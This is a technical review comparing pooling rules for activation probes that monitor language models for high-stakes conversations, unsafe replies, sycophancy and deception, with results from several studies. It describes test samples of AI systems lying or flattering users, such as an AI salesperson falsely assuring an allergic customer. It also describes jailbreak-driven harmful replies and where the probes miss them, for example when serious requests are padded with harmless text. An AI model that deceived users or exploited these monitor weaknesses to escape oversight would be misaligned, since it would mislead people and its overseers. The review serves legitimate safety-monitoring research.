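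In the usual implementation of AdamW, each step shrinks a weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. For Kramár and colleagues, this shrinks the weights by only 0.03% over the run. The low learning rate and limited number of steps probably constrain their probes far more. The researchers report mild overfitting at most, despite 1,000 passes over the same texts.

EleutherAI chooses the weight decay by five-fold cross-validation. It splits the training texts into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for testing. Trying four weight decay values this way takes 20 training runs per probe. EleutherAI then computes the final score on the remaining 20% of the dataset. This procedure uses scarce data well, but it selects the best value for texts similar to the training data, which may not be the best for texts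 from other sources.

### Choosing the threshold

Attacks make up 62% of Kramár and colleagues' training set, a far larger share than in real traffic. The probe's outputs therefore overstate the chance that an ordinary request is an attack, and the threshold has to be set to correct for this.

They use validation texts to choose among 100 seeds and to set the threshold that minimises their weighted average of error rates. To keep these choices independent of the final test, they place each prompt in only one set, and they use ordinary requests unrelated to coding for validation and ordinary coding requests for the test.

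The validation set contains only short attacks and ordinary short requests, so only the weights for false alarms on ordinary requests (50) and missed attacks (5) matter at this stage. Under the rule, false alarms can rise by one percentage point only if this reduces missed attacks by more than ten points.

An earlier version of the study gave missed attacks a weight of 1. With that weight, the attention probe flagged 0.08% of ordinary short requests in the test and missed 19.5% of short attacks. With a weight of 5, it flagged 0.3% and missed 10.0%. The architecture and training texts were the same, but the change in weight may also have changed which seed was chosen.

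### Why learned pooling needs more from its data

A mean-pooled linear probe learns only the direction in activation space that separates the classes. Its loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. A little weight decay makes the minimum unique, so any optimiser that runs long enough finds the same probe.

An attention probe also has to learn a query vector that picks out the relevant tokens. Because the labels apply to whole texts, the probe has to learn this from patterns that recur across many of them. With only a dozen harmful examples, training may not distinguish the real evidence from an irrelevant phrase that happens to occur in most of them.

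The query and value vectors also depend on each other during training. The query vector's gradient contains the token values, which at first come from a random value vector and are poor indicators of which tokens matter. The value vector is trained on a weighted average whose weights depend on the query vector. The loss is no longer convex, so training runs from different starting points can end with different probes.

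This isn't a problem if every token carries the same evidence. The values are then nearly equal, the differences $s_t - f$ are close to zero, and training barely changes the query vector. The attention probe therefore stays close to a plain average over tokens, which suits such texts.

### Unbalanced labels

Harmful texts are usually rare in realistic data, which affects training as well as testing. If 2% of the texts are harmful, a probe that always outputs 0.02 has an average loss of 0.098, whereas the lowest loss for a constant output on balanced data is 0.693. Learning to find the relevant tokens can therefore reduce the loss only a little when the data is this unbalanced.

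Class balancing corrects for uneven class sizes by giving the rare class a larger weight in the loss. With 12 harmful and 588 harmless texts, each harmful text would count 49 times as much as a harmless one, so that both classes have the same total weight.

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) compared learned and fixed pooling on labels of this kind. They wanted a probe that developers can train on one language model and use on another. Activations from different models are not directly comparable, so Bakker and Louizos described each token by the angles between its activations and those of 600 reference texts, called anchors. Every model processes the same anchors, so the 600 numbers have a similar meaning in each model.

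Six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered 1,000 prompts from each of two safety datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat. Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, labelled 2% to 12% of the answers unsafe, depending on the model and the dataset. Each training set had 600 texts, so the most skewed one contained about 12 unsafe answers.

Bakker and Louizos trained and tested mean-pooled linear probes on the same model with these anchor-based inputs, and the probes reached an average AUROC of 0.946 on BeaverTails and 0.886 on Toxic-chat. Single-head attention probes did consistently worse on both datasets, and also when transferred to another model. Bakker and Louizos call the AUROC gaps large but give no figures for them.

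Class balancing helped the attention probes substantially. On BeaverTails, their AUROC after transfer to another model was then only slightly below that of the linear probes. They remained clearly behind the linear probes in the other comparisons, including the detection rate at a 10% false positive rate. Balancing changed the linear probes' AUROC by between −0.021 and +0.004, so it hurt them more than it helped. One likely reason is that a linear probe can account for most of the imbalance by adjusting its constant, which shifts all scores equally and leaves their order unchanged, while the attention probe's query vector can't compensate in this way.

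But the imbalance cannot fully explain the failure. When Bakker and Louizos trained attention probes on ordinary activations with the same kind of labels, the probes came close to the mean-pooled linear probe, both in AUROC and at low false positive rates. The failure occurred only when attention pooling was combined with anchor-based inputs. It also varied with text length. On BeaverTails, the attention probe nearly matched the linear one on short answers but fell well behind on long ones, where it had more tokens to attend to.

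Bakker and Louizos leave open whether the gap came from too little data, too little regularisation or something else. Raising the weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 brought small gains, but this was a weak test. They trained for at most 20 passes in batches of 64, or about 200 steps, at a learning rate of 0.001. With the usual AdamW, even the higher weight decay shrinks the weights by only about 2% over such a run.

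### Training with a handful of positive examples

A developer who wants to detect a rare kind of misbehaviour may have three confirmed cases and thousands of harmless records. The developer can either train on all the records or discard most of the harmless ones so that the classes are equal in size.

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) compared the two options on two tasks. In the first, probes on Gemma-2-9B were trained to detect spam emails, with 1,750 harmless emails available for training. In the second, probes on Llama-3.3-70B were trained to detect dishonest answers in MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to lie about something it knows, with 340 honest answers available. The researchers varied the number of positive examples from 1 to 150 and repeated each experiment with ten seeds.

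One study tested 13 probes. Twelve combined one of three scoring methods with one of four fixed pooling rules (mean, maximum, last token and softmax). The scoring methods were a linear probe, a linear probe on sparse autoencoder features, and a comparison of each text with the average activation of each of the two classes. The thirteenth was a single-head attention probe.

The table shows how much the five best probes gained on average from using all the negative examples instead of a balanced set. Each cell gives the change in AUROC, then the change in detection rate at a 1% false positive rate. The SMS messages test whether probes trained on email spam also work on unfamiliar text.

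| Test | 1 to 10 positives | 50 to 150 positives |
|---|---|---|
| Email spam | +0.045 / +0.093 | 0.000 / +0.015 |
| MASK | +0.055 / +0.034 | +0.007 / +0.041 |
| SMS spam | +0.012 / −0.031 | −0.011 / −0.059 |

Extra negative examples helped most when positives were scarcest. They give a probe more information about ordinary text, which is useful even when it has few positives to train on. The benefit did not carry over reliably to the SMS messages, where the detection rate fell.

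The attention probe was an exception to the general pattern. On email spam, Tyagi and Heimersheim found that it had a lower AUROC when trained on the unbalanced set, but often a high detection rate when trained on balanced data. They suggest that the many negative examples in the unbalanced set overwhelmed it.

The training procedure may explain much of this. The paper describes a class-weighted loss only for the linear and sparse autoencoder probes. If the attention probe's loss was unweighted, nothing corrected for the class imbalance, which is 350 to 1 with five positives and 1,750 negatives. At that ratio, a probe can reach a loss of about 0.02 while ignoring its input. The attention probe's training also stopped after ten passes without an improvement of at least 0.005. If this rule applied to an unweighted loss, a probe at 0.02 had to cut its loss by a quarter within ten passes or training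 would end. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a class-weighted attention probe would perform with so few positives.

A developer can also create more positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim had GPT-4o mini write new spam emails based on one to ten real ones. Doubling the number of positives in this way raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.026 and their detection rate by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Ten or twenty times as many made the average worse, probably because the probes learned the style of the generated emails. Sparse autoencoder probes kept improving even at the highest ratios, while probes that compare a text with class averages got much worse.

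Having few positives also makes validation difficult. Tyagi and Heimersheim used fixed settings for their main results because setting examples aside for validation would have left too few for training. A developer with few positives can still choose a threshold for a given false positive rate, since that requires only harmless texts. But three positives are too few to estimate how many harmful texts the threshold will miss.

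According to the paper, spam is a simple concept for a language model, so a probe that detects spam may not detect subtle misbehaviour. Both tasks also left out texts that the language model itself misjudged, which probably made detection easier.

### What the training examples contrast

Adding training examples does not help if they teach the probe the wrong distinction. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly deception detection depends on the contrast in the training data.

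The researchers trained linear probes on instruction pairs, which combine the same factual statement with two different system prompts (instructions that the model receives before a conversation). One prompt was for acting as an honest person and the other for acting as a deceptive one. The researchers inserted the statement, for example "The blue whale is the…", as the model's reply. They then trained the probe to predict from the reply's activations which prompt came before it. They left out the last five tokens so that the probe could not learn whether the completed statement was true instead.

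An attention probe would also need to be restricted to the reply. If its input included the system prompt, the query vector could learn to pick out the word "deceptive", and the probe would be useless on texts without that word.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of instruction pair, set of facts, layer and token selection. They then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each factor explained, and repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B.

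| Factor | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Token selection | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The shares depend on how much the options for each factor differed. The sets of facts differed in subject and sentence structure, and the instructions ranged from white lies to forgery. For token selection, the study varied which tokens of a short reply went into the probe, such as the first five or all but the last five. It did not compare mean pooling with max pooling or learned attention, so the low figure for token selection doesn't show that pooling is unimportant.

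On ten test datasets, the standard pair of an honest and a deceptive person gave a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single pair, selected on a small validation set, reached 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because the choice used the test results.

Another experiment avoided this problem by generating test data for 16 known types of deception. The probe trained on the matching type beat the standard probe for 12 of them, but ranked in the top three for only eight. Matching the instructions to the expected type of deception therefore seems to help, but not reliably.

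The largest improvement came on a part of MASK where the standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374, which is worse than guessing. Training a probe on instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions permit leaving out damaging facts, and it answers a question about software faults truthfully. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions for overt lies classified it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the standard probe reacts when a model departs from what its role calls for, even by telling the truth.

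They also trained the same kind of linear probe directly on part of each test dataset and tested it on the rest. These probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So the activations contained nearly all the information needed to separate honest from deceptive replies within each dataset, and the instruction-pair probes missed much of it because they had learned a different distinction from their training examples.

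## Detecting high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues also trained their probes on invented examples, but tested them mostly on texts from real people. They varied both the pooling rule and the training data, so their study allows a rough comparison of how much each matters. They released the study in June 2025, presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, and released a revised version in January 2026.

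McKenzie and colleagues define a conversation as high-stakes if it indicates that a language model's output or actions could have substantial real-world consequences. A conversation can meet this definition whatever the user's intentions, whether a patient is asking for medical advice or someone is asking for help with money laundering. They argue that such conversations are worth detecting because mistakes do more harm in them and because language models behave more deceptively under pressure.

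### Training texts from GPT-4o

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all of the roughly 8,000 training texts. When simply asked for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, it produced messages whose stakes were too easy to tell from a few words, so the researchers split the task into steps.

First, GPT-4o described a pair of situations for a given subject, type of user and kind of impact. Given the environment, teachers and students, and permanent harm, it described a class that finds dead fish on a beach and traces them to a chemical plant's illegal waste (high stakes), and a school composting project in which students lose interest (low stakes). GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, with instructions to keep the two as similar as possible. Both messages in this pair are anxious questions of about the same length, one about how to gather evidence against the plant and the other about how to revive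 enthusiasm for compost. Across the dataset, the researchers varied tone, length, style and language. About 61% of the texts are in English and the rest in Hindi, German or French.

GPT-4o also labelled the texts, rating the stakes of each from 1 to 10 and its confidence in that rating on the same scale. The researchers discarded texts with a stakes score of 4 to 7 or a confidence score below 8.

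The researchers trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words in a text and how often each occurs, to find words that still indicated the stakes. The classifier associated words such as "safety", "crisis" and "emergency" with high stakes, and "minor", "simple" and "whiskers" with low stakes. The researchers removed the texts that depended most on such words. They report that the classifier was 88.9% accurate on the training data, but don't say whether they measured this before or after removing those texts.

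A classifier trained on word statistics did far worse than the attention probe on the test sets, so the probe must have learned more than a list of alarming words.

### Six test sets

The researchers took the test texts from six existing datasets. GPT-4o rated these too, and the researchers again dropped the ambiguous ones, then balanced each set so that half of its texts were high-stakes. To check the labels, team members rated 20 texts from each dataset, with two people rating each text. The last two columns of the table show how often their high-or-low judgements matched GPT-4o's and each other's.

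| Dataset | Contents | Test texts | Average tokens | Match with GPT-4o | Match between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with a chatbot, many with harmful requests | 2,984 | 276 | 89% | 80% |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to elicit harmful replies | 1,513 | 23 | 75% | 58% |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations in which a model uses software tools | 734 | 804 | 87% | 79% |
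| MT Samples | Medical reports | 604 | 785 | 93% | 85% |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 | 170 | 92% | 85% |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | 328 | 84% | 78% |

The synthetic texts average 99 tokens and contain a single message, while three of the test sets have conversations with several turns. The training texts also differ much more in vocabulary from every test set than from held-out synthetic texts.

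For four of the datasets, the researchers used separate development texts to compare probe designs. Mental Health and Aya Redteaming had no development texts, so they are a stricter test of how well a probe handles unfamiliar material.

### Comparing six pooling rules

All the main probes read layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers. The researchers chose this layer by cross-validation on the synthetic texts with an early probe design. In a later run, a mean-pooled probe was most accurate at layer 30, and its accuracy declined only slowly at later layers, so the exact layer probably made little difference.

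The study compared six probe designs: mean pooling, the last token, the maximum, the maximum of rolling means over 40 tokens, softmax pooling and single-head attention. Each design was trained three times with different seeds. Attention, softmax and mean pooling performed best, while the last-token probe performed poorly on every dataset. The two probes that used a maximum came close to the best three only on MTS Dialog.

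McKenzie and colleagues suggest that judging the stakes often requires the whole conversation, and only the three leading rules combine all the tokens. This would also explain why learned weights improved so little on a plain average.

The researchers used the attention probe for their remaining experiments because it had the highest mean AUROC on the development texts, above 0.95. On the test texts, the softmax probe scored slightly higher.

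This doesn't show that softmax pooling is the better design. When several designs perform about equally well, the one that scores highest on a development set usually does so partly by luck, which doesn't carry over to new texts. The mix of datasets also changed between development and test. The Mental Health dataset, which wasn't used to choose the design, makes up a sixth of the test average. On that dataset, a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B classifier beat the attention probe but lost to the softmax probe.

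Test set size also limits how precisely the probes can be ranked. MTS Dialog counts as much in the average as HH-RLHF, although it has only 43 high-stakes and 43 low-stakes texts. An AUROC of 0.9 on so few texts has a standard error of about 0.035. Comparing two probes on the same texts cancels part of this error, but probably not enough to tell whether a small difference is real. The study's error bars cover only the variation between training runs, not the choice of test texts.

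The training settings also differed, because McKenzie and colleagues tuned them separately for each probe. This is fair to each design, but it means that the probes being compared differed in more than their pooling rule. Training stopped after 50 passes without improvement for the attention probe and after 10 for the softmax probe. The attention probe's final learning rate was also five times higher than the softmax probe's.

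The results therefore support ranking attention, softmax and mean pooling above the last token and the two maximum rules, but not ranking those top three against each other.

### Detection rates

The attention probe reached a mean AUROC of 0.916 over the six test sets, compared with more than 0.99 on held-out synthetic texts. Attention probes on smaller models scored nearly as high, at 0.913 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.887 for Llama-3.1-8B.

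McKenzie and colleagues compared their probes with language models that classify the text itself. They fine-tuned some of these models on the same synthetic texts. They only prompted the others, giving each model the conversation and two ready-made verdicts and comparing the probabilities it assigned to each verdict. The probes were about as good as classifiers with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Prompted Llama-3.3-70B was better, but the paper gives its mean AUROC as both 0.929 and 0.970, so the probe trailed it by either about 0.01 or about 0.05.

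The gap is clearer at a strict threshold. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes texts and the best language model classifier detected 55%. The probes' detection rate was low on every dataset except MT Samples. MTS Dialog has 43 low-stakes texts, so a single false alarm gives a false positive rate of 2.3%, and the threshold has to lie above the highest-scoring low-stakes text to stay within 1%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the other classifiers should act alone where false alarms directly affect users. They consider probes more useful as a first filter for a larger classifier, at false positive rates of 20% to 40%.

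### How many synthetic texts a probe needs

The mean probe performed best with small training sets, and the attention and softmax probes overtook it only with more data. The attention probe presumably needed more data because it has a second vector to learn. The softmax probe has only one vector, like the mean probe, but it probably needed more data because that vector also sets the weights. If a small training set yields a poor vector, both probes score the tokens badly, but the softmax probe also gives the most weight to the wrong ones.

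Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how softmax probes improve as the training set grows. The study reused the four high-stakes datasets that have development texts, with Gemma-3-27B as the main model. Four other language models wrote new training texts from a description of the kinds of conversation in the test sets. The high-stakes probes improved little beyond 110 to 170 training texts, compared with the 8,000 that McKenzie and colleagues used.

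The number of texts a probe needs depends strongly on what it has to detect. Probes for whether a reply follows the user's instructions needed at least 350 texts, and some were still improving at 590. Checkervarty attributes the difference to how well one kind of example substitutes for another. A high-stakes probe trained on generated texts of a single kind, such as medical reports, reached a median AUROC of 0.98 on generated texts of the other kinds, compared with 0.80 for instruction following. With real texts, the figures fell to 0.87 for high-stakes and 0.59 for instruction following.

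These small numbers don't include all the labelled data used. Checkervarty also used real development texts, 1,908 of them for high stakes, to decide when to stop training. A developer without such texts might need more synthetic ones or get a worse probe. Every probe in the study used softmax pooling, so the results don't show how many texts an attention probe needs.

### Adding examples from deployment

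Training on a few labelled texts from the setting where the probe will be used helped much more than the choice among the leading pooling rules. McKenzie and colleagues took probes already trained on the synthetic texts and trained them for 20 more passes on development texts, half of them high-stakes. They report that 32 of these texts raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97.

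The gain from 32 examples was about as large as the difference between the attention probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. By contrast, attention, softmax and mean pooling differed so little that attention and softmax changed order between the development and test texts.

Probes trained first on synthetic texts and then on development texts did better than probes trained only on development texts, even with 256 development texts. The advantage shrank as the number of development texts grew.

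With enough of these examples, the probes also overtook prompted Llama-3.3-70B. That comparison favours the probes, because the prompted model had no examples from the datasets, and the researchers did not fine-tune any language model classifier on them. Some of the gain may also come from the probes learning how GPT-4o rates a particular kind of text, which would be less valuable than detecting high stakes more accurately.

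Checkervarty's results also suggest that the training texts are the main limit on performance. The softmax probes reached a mean AUROC of 0.981 when trained on part of each real dataset and tested on the rest. The activations and a simple pooling rule were therefore enough for almost perfect ranking on these datasets, as they were for the linear deception probes of Natarajan and colleagues.

Results on HH-RLHF show that other choices can matter a lot even when the pooling rule stays the same. McKenzie and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.95, while Bajwa and Poesio's best mean-pooled probe reached only 0.774 on the same 2,984 conversations. Both teams trained on the same synthetic dataset, though Bajwa and Poesio used only part of it. Bajwa and Poesio also used a smaller language model, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since McKenzie and colleagues averaged 0.887 over six datasets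 with a model of that size. Checkervarty's learning curves suggest that the smaller number of training texts is also an unlikely cause. The two teams also differed in which layer they used, how they regularised the probe, and whether they included template tokens. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

### Which texts the probes misjudge

McKenzie and colleagues wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand to find weaknesses in the attention probe. Alarming words in harmless requests caused false positives, as with the question about emergency exit doors. Mild words also lowered the scores of serious texts. The phrase "minor wound" could make a score lower than the context warranted, and ethical language could disguise a request, as in a prompt advocating "responsible money laundering".

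"Emergency" and "minor" were among the words that the bag-of-words classifier found most predictive in the training texts. The filtering evidently didn't remove every such association, and the probe learned some of them. A different pooling rule probably wouldn't fix this, because the problem is in the features the probe learned to use.

Humour could also lower the score of a high-stakes prompt. The researchers suspect that the language model itself may misread the user's intent in such cases. If so, the activations would already contain the mistake.

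Another failure involved high-stakes requests inside harmless text. One prompt asked for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona and then for instructions on harassing people on the streets. The itinerary lowered the score. An attention probe could in principle put nearly all its weight on the second request, but the synthetic texts provided little training for this. GPT-4o wrote each text about a single situation, so serious requests rarely appeared alongside unrelated harmless ones.

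The test sets revealed further errors:

- On Mental Health, the probes often flagged very short posts without context, such as "What's the schedule?".
- On ToolACE, they missed conversations whose stakes depended on the setting. Looking up a stock price is routine, but GPT-4o rated it as high-stakes when an AI agent did it for a company that trades on the result.
- HH-RLHF and Aya Redteaming contain references that the training texts hardly cover. One prompt asks for a funny story about sati, the historical practice of burning a widow on her husband's funeral pyre.

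On most datasets, the probes also gave lower scores than GPT-4o's ratings would justify. This does not affect AUROC, but a threshold of 0.5 would miss more high-stakes texts than an operator might expect.

### One model labelled everything

GPT-4o wrote the training texts and labelled both the training and test texts. A high AUROC therefore shows that a probe's scores agree with GPT-4o's labels. If GPT-4o consistently overrates the stakes of one kind of conversation, a probe that reproduces this error gets a higher AUROC.

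McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the labels by comparing them with their own ratings. On average, the raters agreed with GPT-4o on 86.7% of the texts and with each other on 77.6%, which is decent evidence that the labels aren't arbitrary. However, the raters were members of the team, they rated only 20 texts per dataset, and GPT-4o's filter had already removed the texts it classed as ambiguous. Agreement on ordinary conversations would probably be lower.

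The problem is clearest on Aya Redteaming, where two people agreed on only 58% of the texts. Coin flips would give about 50% on a balanced set. The probes still reached an AUROC of 0.90 and beat every other classifier except prompted Llama-3.3-70B. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the concept of high stakes varies between language models on this dataset, and point out that both leading methods rely on Llama-3.3-70B. If they are right, part of the probes' score reflects how closely Llama's concept of high stakes matches GPT-4o's.

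Some of the probe's apparent errors may be labeling errors. For example, the false positives the paper lists on Mental Health include posts in which people mention wanting to kill themselves but also write politely or hopefully.

The team also tested whether the labels predict anything beyond GPT-4o's judgement, by comparing its stakes ratings with how deceptively Llama-3.3-70B behaved. The results support the labels only weakly. Higher stakes went with more deception in two kinds of test, had no clear relation to it in two others, and went with less deception in a test where the model had to report possible rule violations to an auditor.

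Dropping the ambiguous texts also made the test easier, so the 43% detection rate applies only to clear cases. Real traffic contains many conversations that would score between 4 and 7, and an operator has to decide about those too.

The shared labels are less of a problem when comparing pooling rules, because all six designs were trained on the same labels and given the same test. A consistent bias in GPT-4o's judgement would probably raise or lower their scores together, though it could slightly favour one design, for example if single words strongly affect both GPT-4o's labels and a maximum rule's scores. People dispute about one label in eight, so a small lead for attention or softmax pooling could come from the labels alone.

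## Detecting harmful replies, deception and a model's unstated answer

A reader can usually tell from the words whether a conversation is high-stakes or a reply is unsafe. But an honest assistant and a deceptive one can write the same sentence, and a model partway through its reasoning may not have written its answer yet. In these cases, a probe has to use information that isn't in the words it scores, and a high detection rate doesn't show where that information came from.

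### Unsafe replies

*When Do Model Internals Help?* compares four pooling rules on replies by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. The researchers trained the probes on 20,000 exchanges from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, half of them with unsafe replies. For the test, they attacked the model with two kinds of jailbreak, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The test set had 346 harmful and 483 safe replies, as classified by a language model.

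The first two results columns in the table are for complete replies. The last three are for a test of early detection, in which the probes rescored each reply every 32 characters and raised an alarm at the first score above a threshold.

| Pooling rule | AUROC | Detection rate / false positive rate | Harmful replies caught early or late | Safe replies flagged | Median position of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
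| Mean | 0.982 | 89.6% / 3.9% | 90.8% | 8.1% | 29% of the reply |
| Last token | 0.972 | 73.7% / 2.5% | 61.8% | 14.5% | 26% |
| Rolling mean, 16 tokens | 0.971 | 92.8% / 6.8% | 91.3% | 1.7% | 14% |
| Attention | 0.965 | 85.5% / 3.9% | 82.4% | 4.7% | 15% |

The attention probe had the lowest AUROC. The researchers aimed for a false positive rate of 1%, but had only 51 safe replies for setting the thresholds. The attention and mean probes happened to have the same false positive rate, so their detection rates can be compared directly. The mean probe caught about four more of every hundred harmful replies. With this many test replies, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.007, which is too large to rank the last-token and rolling probes, but the gap of 0.017 between the mean and attention probes is probably not due to chance in the choice of replies.

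The difference in results may still have little to do with pooling, because the probes were trained differently. The mean and last-token probes trained for up to 200 passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.01, and the researchers kept the version that did best on validation texts. The attention and rolling probes got one pass at a learning rate of 0.001. A short run probably hurts an attention probe most, because its two vectors depend on each other during training. But one pass in small batches can contain many updates, so the attention probe wasn't necessarily undertrained, and a longer run would settle whether it was.

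In the early-detection test, the rolling probe did better than the attention probe on all three measures after equally short training. It caught more harmful replies, caught them slightly sooner, and flagged three of the 172 safe replies, while the attention probe flagged eight.

The researchers also fed replies from two smaller models through Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and applied the same trained probes. One of the smaller models, Qwen3-4B, writes out its reasoning before it replies, and the probes' input included that reasoning.

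| AUROC on replies by | Mean | Last token | Rolling mean | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.971 | 0.965 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.844 | 0.917 | 0.962 | 0.935 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 0.784 | 0.783 | 0.887 | 0.722 |

The attention probe was 0.09 ahead of the mean probe on one set of replies and 0.06 behind it on the other. The same trained probes were tested on both sets, so the reversal must be due to the texts rather than to unequal training. The study doesn't identify which properties of the texts caused it. Only the rolling probe performed reasonably well on both sets.

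A monitor can do all of this without activations. Two language models that read only the text scored 0.995 and 0.996 on Qwen2.5-32B's replies, higher than every probe.

A more demanding experiment tested whether Qwen3-4B's reasoning reveals that a harmful reply is coming. The researchers compared harmful and safe replies to the same prompt so that the monitors couldn't score well just by recognising dangerous requests. The attention probe ranked 58.9% of these pairs correctly and the mean probe 61.1%, while the two text monitors, which read the reasoning, ranked 70.8% and 79.8% correctly. The probes were limited because they used activations from Qwen2.5-32B as it read Qwen3-4B's words. Those activations could not contain anything that Qwen3-4B computed but didn't write down.

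### Sycophancy and deception

Bajwa and Poesio compared five probes on three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. Three used logistic regression, with mean, last-token or attention pooling. The other two used the difference of means, which is the direction from the average activation of one class to that of the other. The table gives each probe's AUROC on texts from outside the training data.

| Probe | High stakes | Sycophancy | Deception, AI Liar | Deception, Roleplaying |
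|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, mean | 0.774 | 0.825 | 0.974 | 0.706 |
| Logistic, last token | 0.686 | 0.847 | 0.818 | 0.554 |
| Logistic, attention | 0.755 | 0.861 | 0.989 | 0.657 |
| Difference of means, mean | 0.737 | 0.802 | 0.992 | 0.654 |
| Difference of means, last token | 0.687 | 0.879 | 0.959 | 0.669 |

The attention probe ranked second on three of the four test sets and third on the other, while each fixed pooling rule did badly on at least one. This modestly supports learned pooling when a developer doesn't know in advance where the evidence will be.

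Bajwa and Poesio plotted a reply of about a dozen tokens in which the attention probe put 38% of its weight on the one word that distinguishes a sycophantic reply from an honest one. The probe could therefore avoid most of the dilution that hurt the mean probes. At a 1% false positive rate, however, it caught only 5% of sycophantic replies, while the difference-of-means probe on the last token caught 20%.

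These probes may detect only agreement with the user, not sycophancy. In the training data, 29% of the non-sycophantic replies also agree with the user, because the user happened to be right. If the test set has the same share, a probe that detects only agreement would rank every sycophantic reply above the 71% of non-sycophantic replies that disagree, and do no better than guessing on the other 29%. Its AUROC would be $0.71 + 0.29 \times 0.5 = 0.855$, nearly the same as the attention probe's 0.861. On familiar subjects the attention probe reached 0.974, which agreement alone can't explain, so it had learned something more, but that may not have carried over to arithmetic. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not measure how well the probes separate sycophantic from honest agreement.

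The deception probes were trained on instruction pairs much like those of Natarajan and colleagues. The probes' input was only the unfinished statement, which had a median length of six tokens, so the attention probe had few tokens to weight and little chance to learn a useful query vector.

The two deception test sets differ in where the evidence is. AI Liar has 27 scenarios, each with an honest and a deceptive version in which the assistant's answer is identical. In one scenario, a sales assistant assures a customer with a cotton allergy that a T-shirt contains no cotton. According to the system prompt, this is true in one version and false in the other. The probes read only the answer, so they can tell the versions apart only from what the model's attention layers have carried over from the system prompt. Four of the five probes still scored above 0.95.

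In Roleplaying, the honest and deceptive answers themselves differ. For example, a student who missed a deadline either admits to procrastinating or invents a grandmother's operation. Even with this difference, the best probe reached only 0.706 and the attention probe 0.657, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. At a 1% false positive rate, they detected 7.8% and 4.9% of the deceptive answers, respectively.

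Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the probes did better on AI Liar because it resembles the training data, where the versions also differ only in their system prompt. If so, the high scores are weaker evidence that the probes detect deception. In the T-shirt scenario, the deceptive version's prompt also states that the assistant badly needs a high reward and gets one for making a sale. The activations of the answer may carry that information too, so a probe could separate the versions by the incentive or pressure in the prompt without detecting an intention to deceive. With 54 texts, the set is also too small to rank the better probes.

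The size of the language model may matter more than the pooling rule. Bajwa and Poesio cite a logistic probe on Llama-3.3-70B that scored 0.964 on Roleplaying, while their own best probe on the 8B model scored 0.706. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and Socha (2025) found a similar trend with linear probes on arguments for wrong answers. Accuracy was at chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70–80% for those above 7 billion, and over 90% for versions trained to reason. But each model wrote its own arguments, so accuracy may have risen because stronger models write arguments that are easier to classify.

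Boxo and colleagues also found that many directions separate deceptive from honest arguments. They repeatedly removed a probe's direction from the activations and looked for another that still worked, finding 20 directions in a 3B model and nearly 100 in a 14B model. A successful probe has found one of many usable directions, so its value vector should not be treated as the model's only representation of deception.

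### Predicting an answer before the model writes it

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how early a model's activations reveal its final answer. The labels are the model's own final answers, so the task needs no annotators.

Their main experiment used DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, on MMLU-Redux, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They used the single-query probe design of Kantamneni and colleagues and trained the probe to predict a letter from A to D. The training examples were chains of thought cut off at random points, so that the probe would work on text of any length. The researchers then applied it at every position in the responses to 528 new questions, computed its accuracy over all positions in each response, and averaged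 over the questions.

The attention probe predicted the final answer with 87.98% accuracy, while a linear probe reached 31.85%, where guessing gives about 28%. This is by far the largest gap between an attention probe and a simpler one in the studies discussed so far. Boppana and colleagues say the linear probe failed because a single token's activation is unlikely to hold the answer at every position in a long text, so the linear probe evidently read one activation at a time, without pooling. Their only other baseline was an attention probe trained on random labels. They didn't test a mean-pooled probe, which would have had access to the same tokens as the attention probe, so the results don't show how much learned attention improves on averaging.

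The attention probe's accuracy here also depends heavily on the learning rate. The researchers tried nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay. At the best weight decay, accuracy was 25.5% with a learning rate of 0.00001, 79.5% with 0.0001 and 88.0% with 0.001. They trained the linear probe with the settings chosen for the attention probe and did not search for its own, so the comparison isn't quite even. The linear probe has a simpler loss to minimise, so this probably lowered its accuracy less than it would have lowered the attention probe's.

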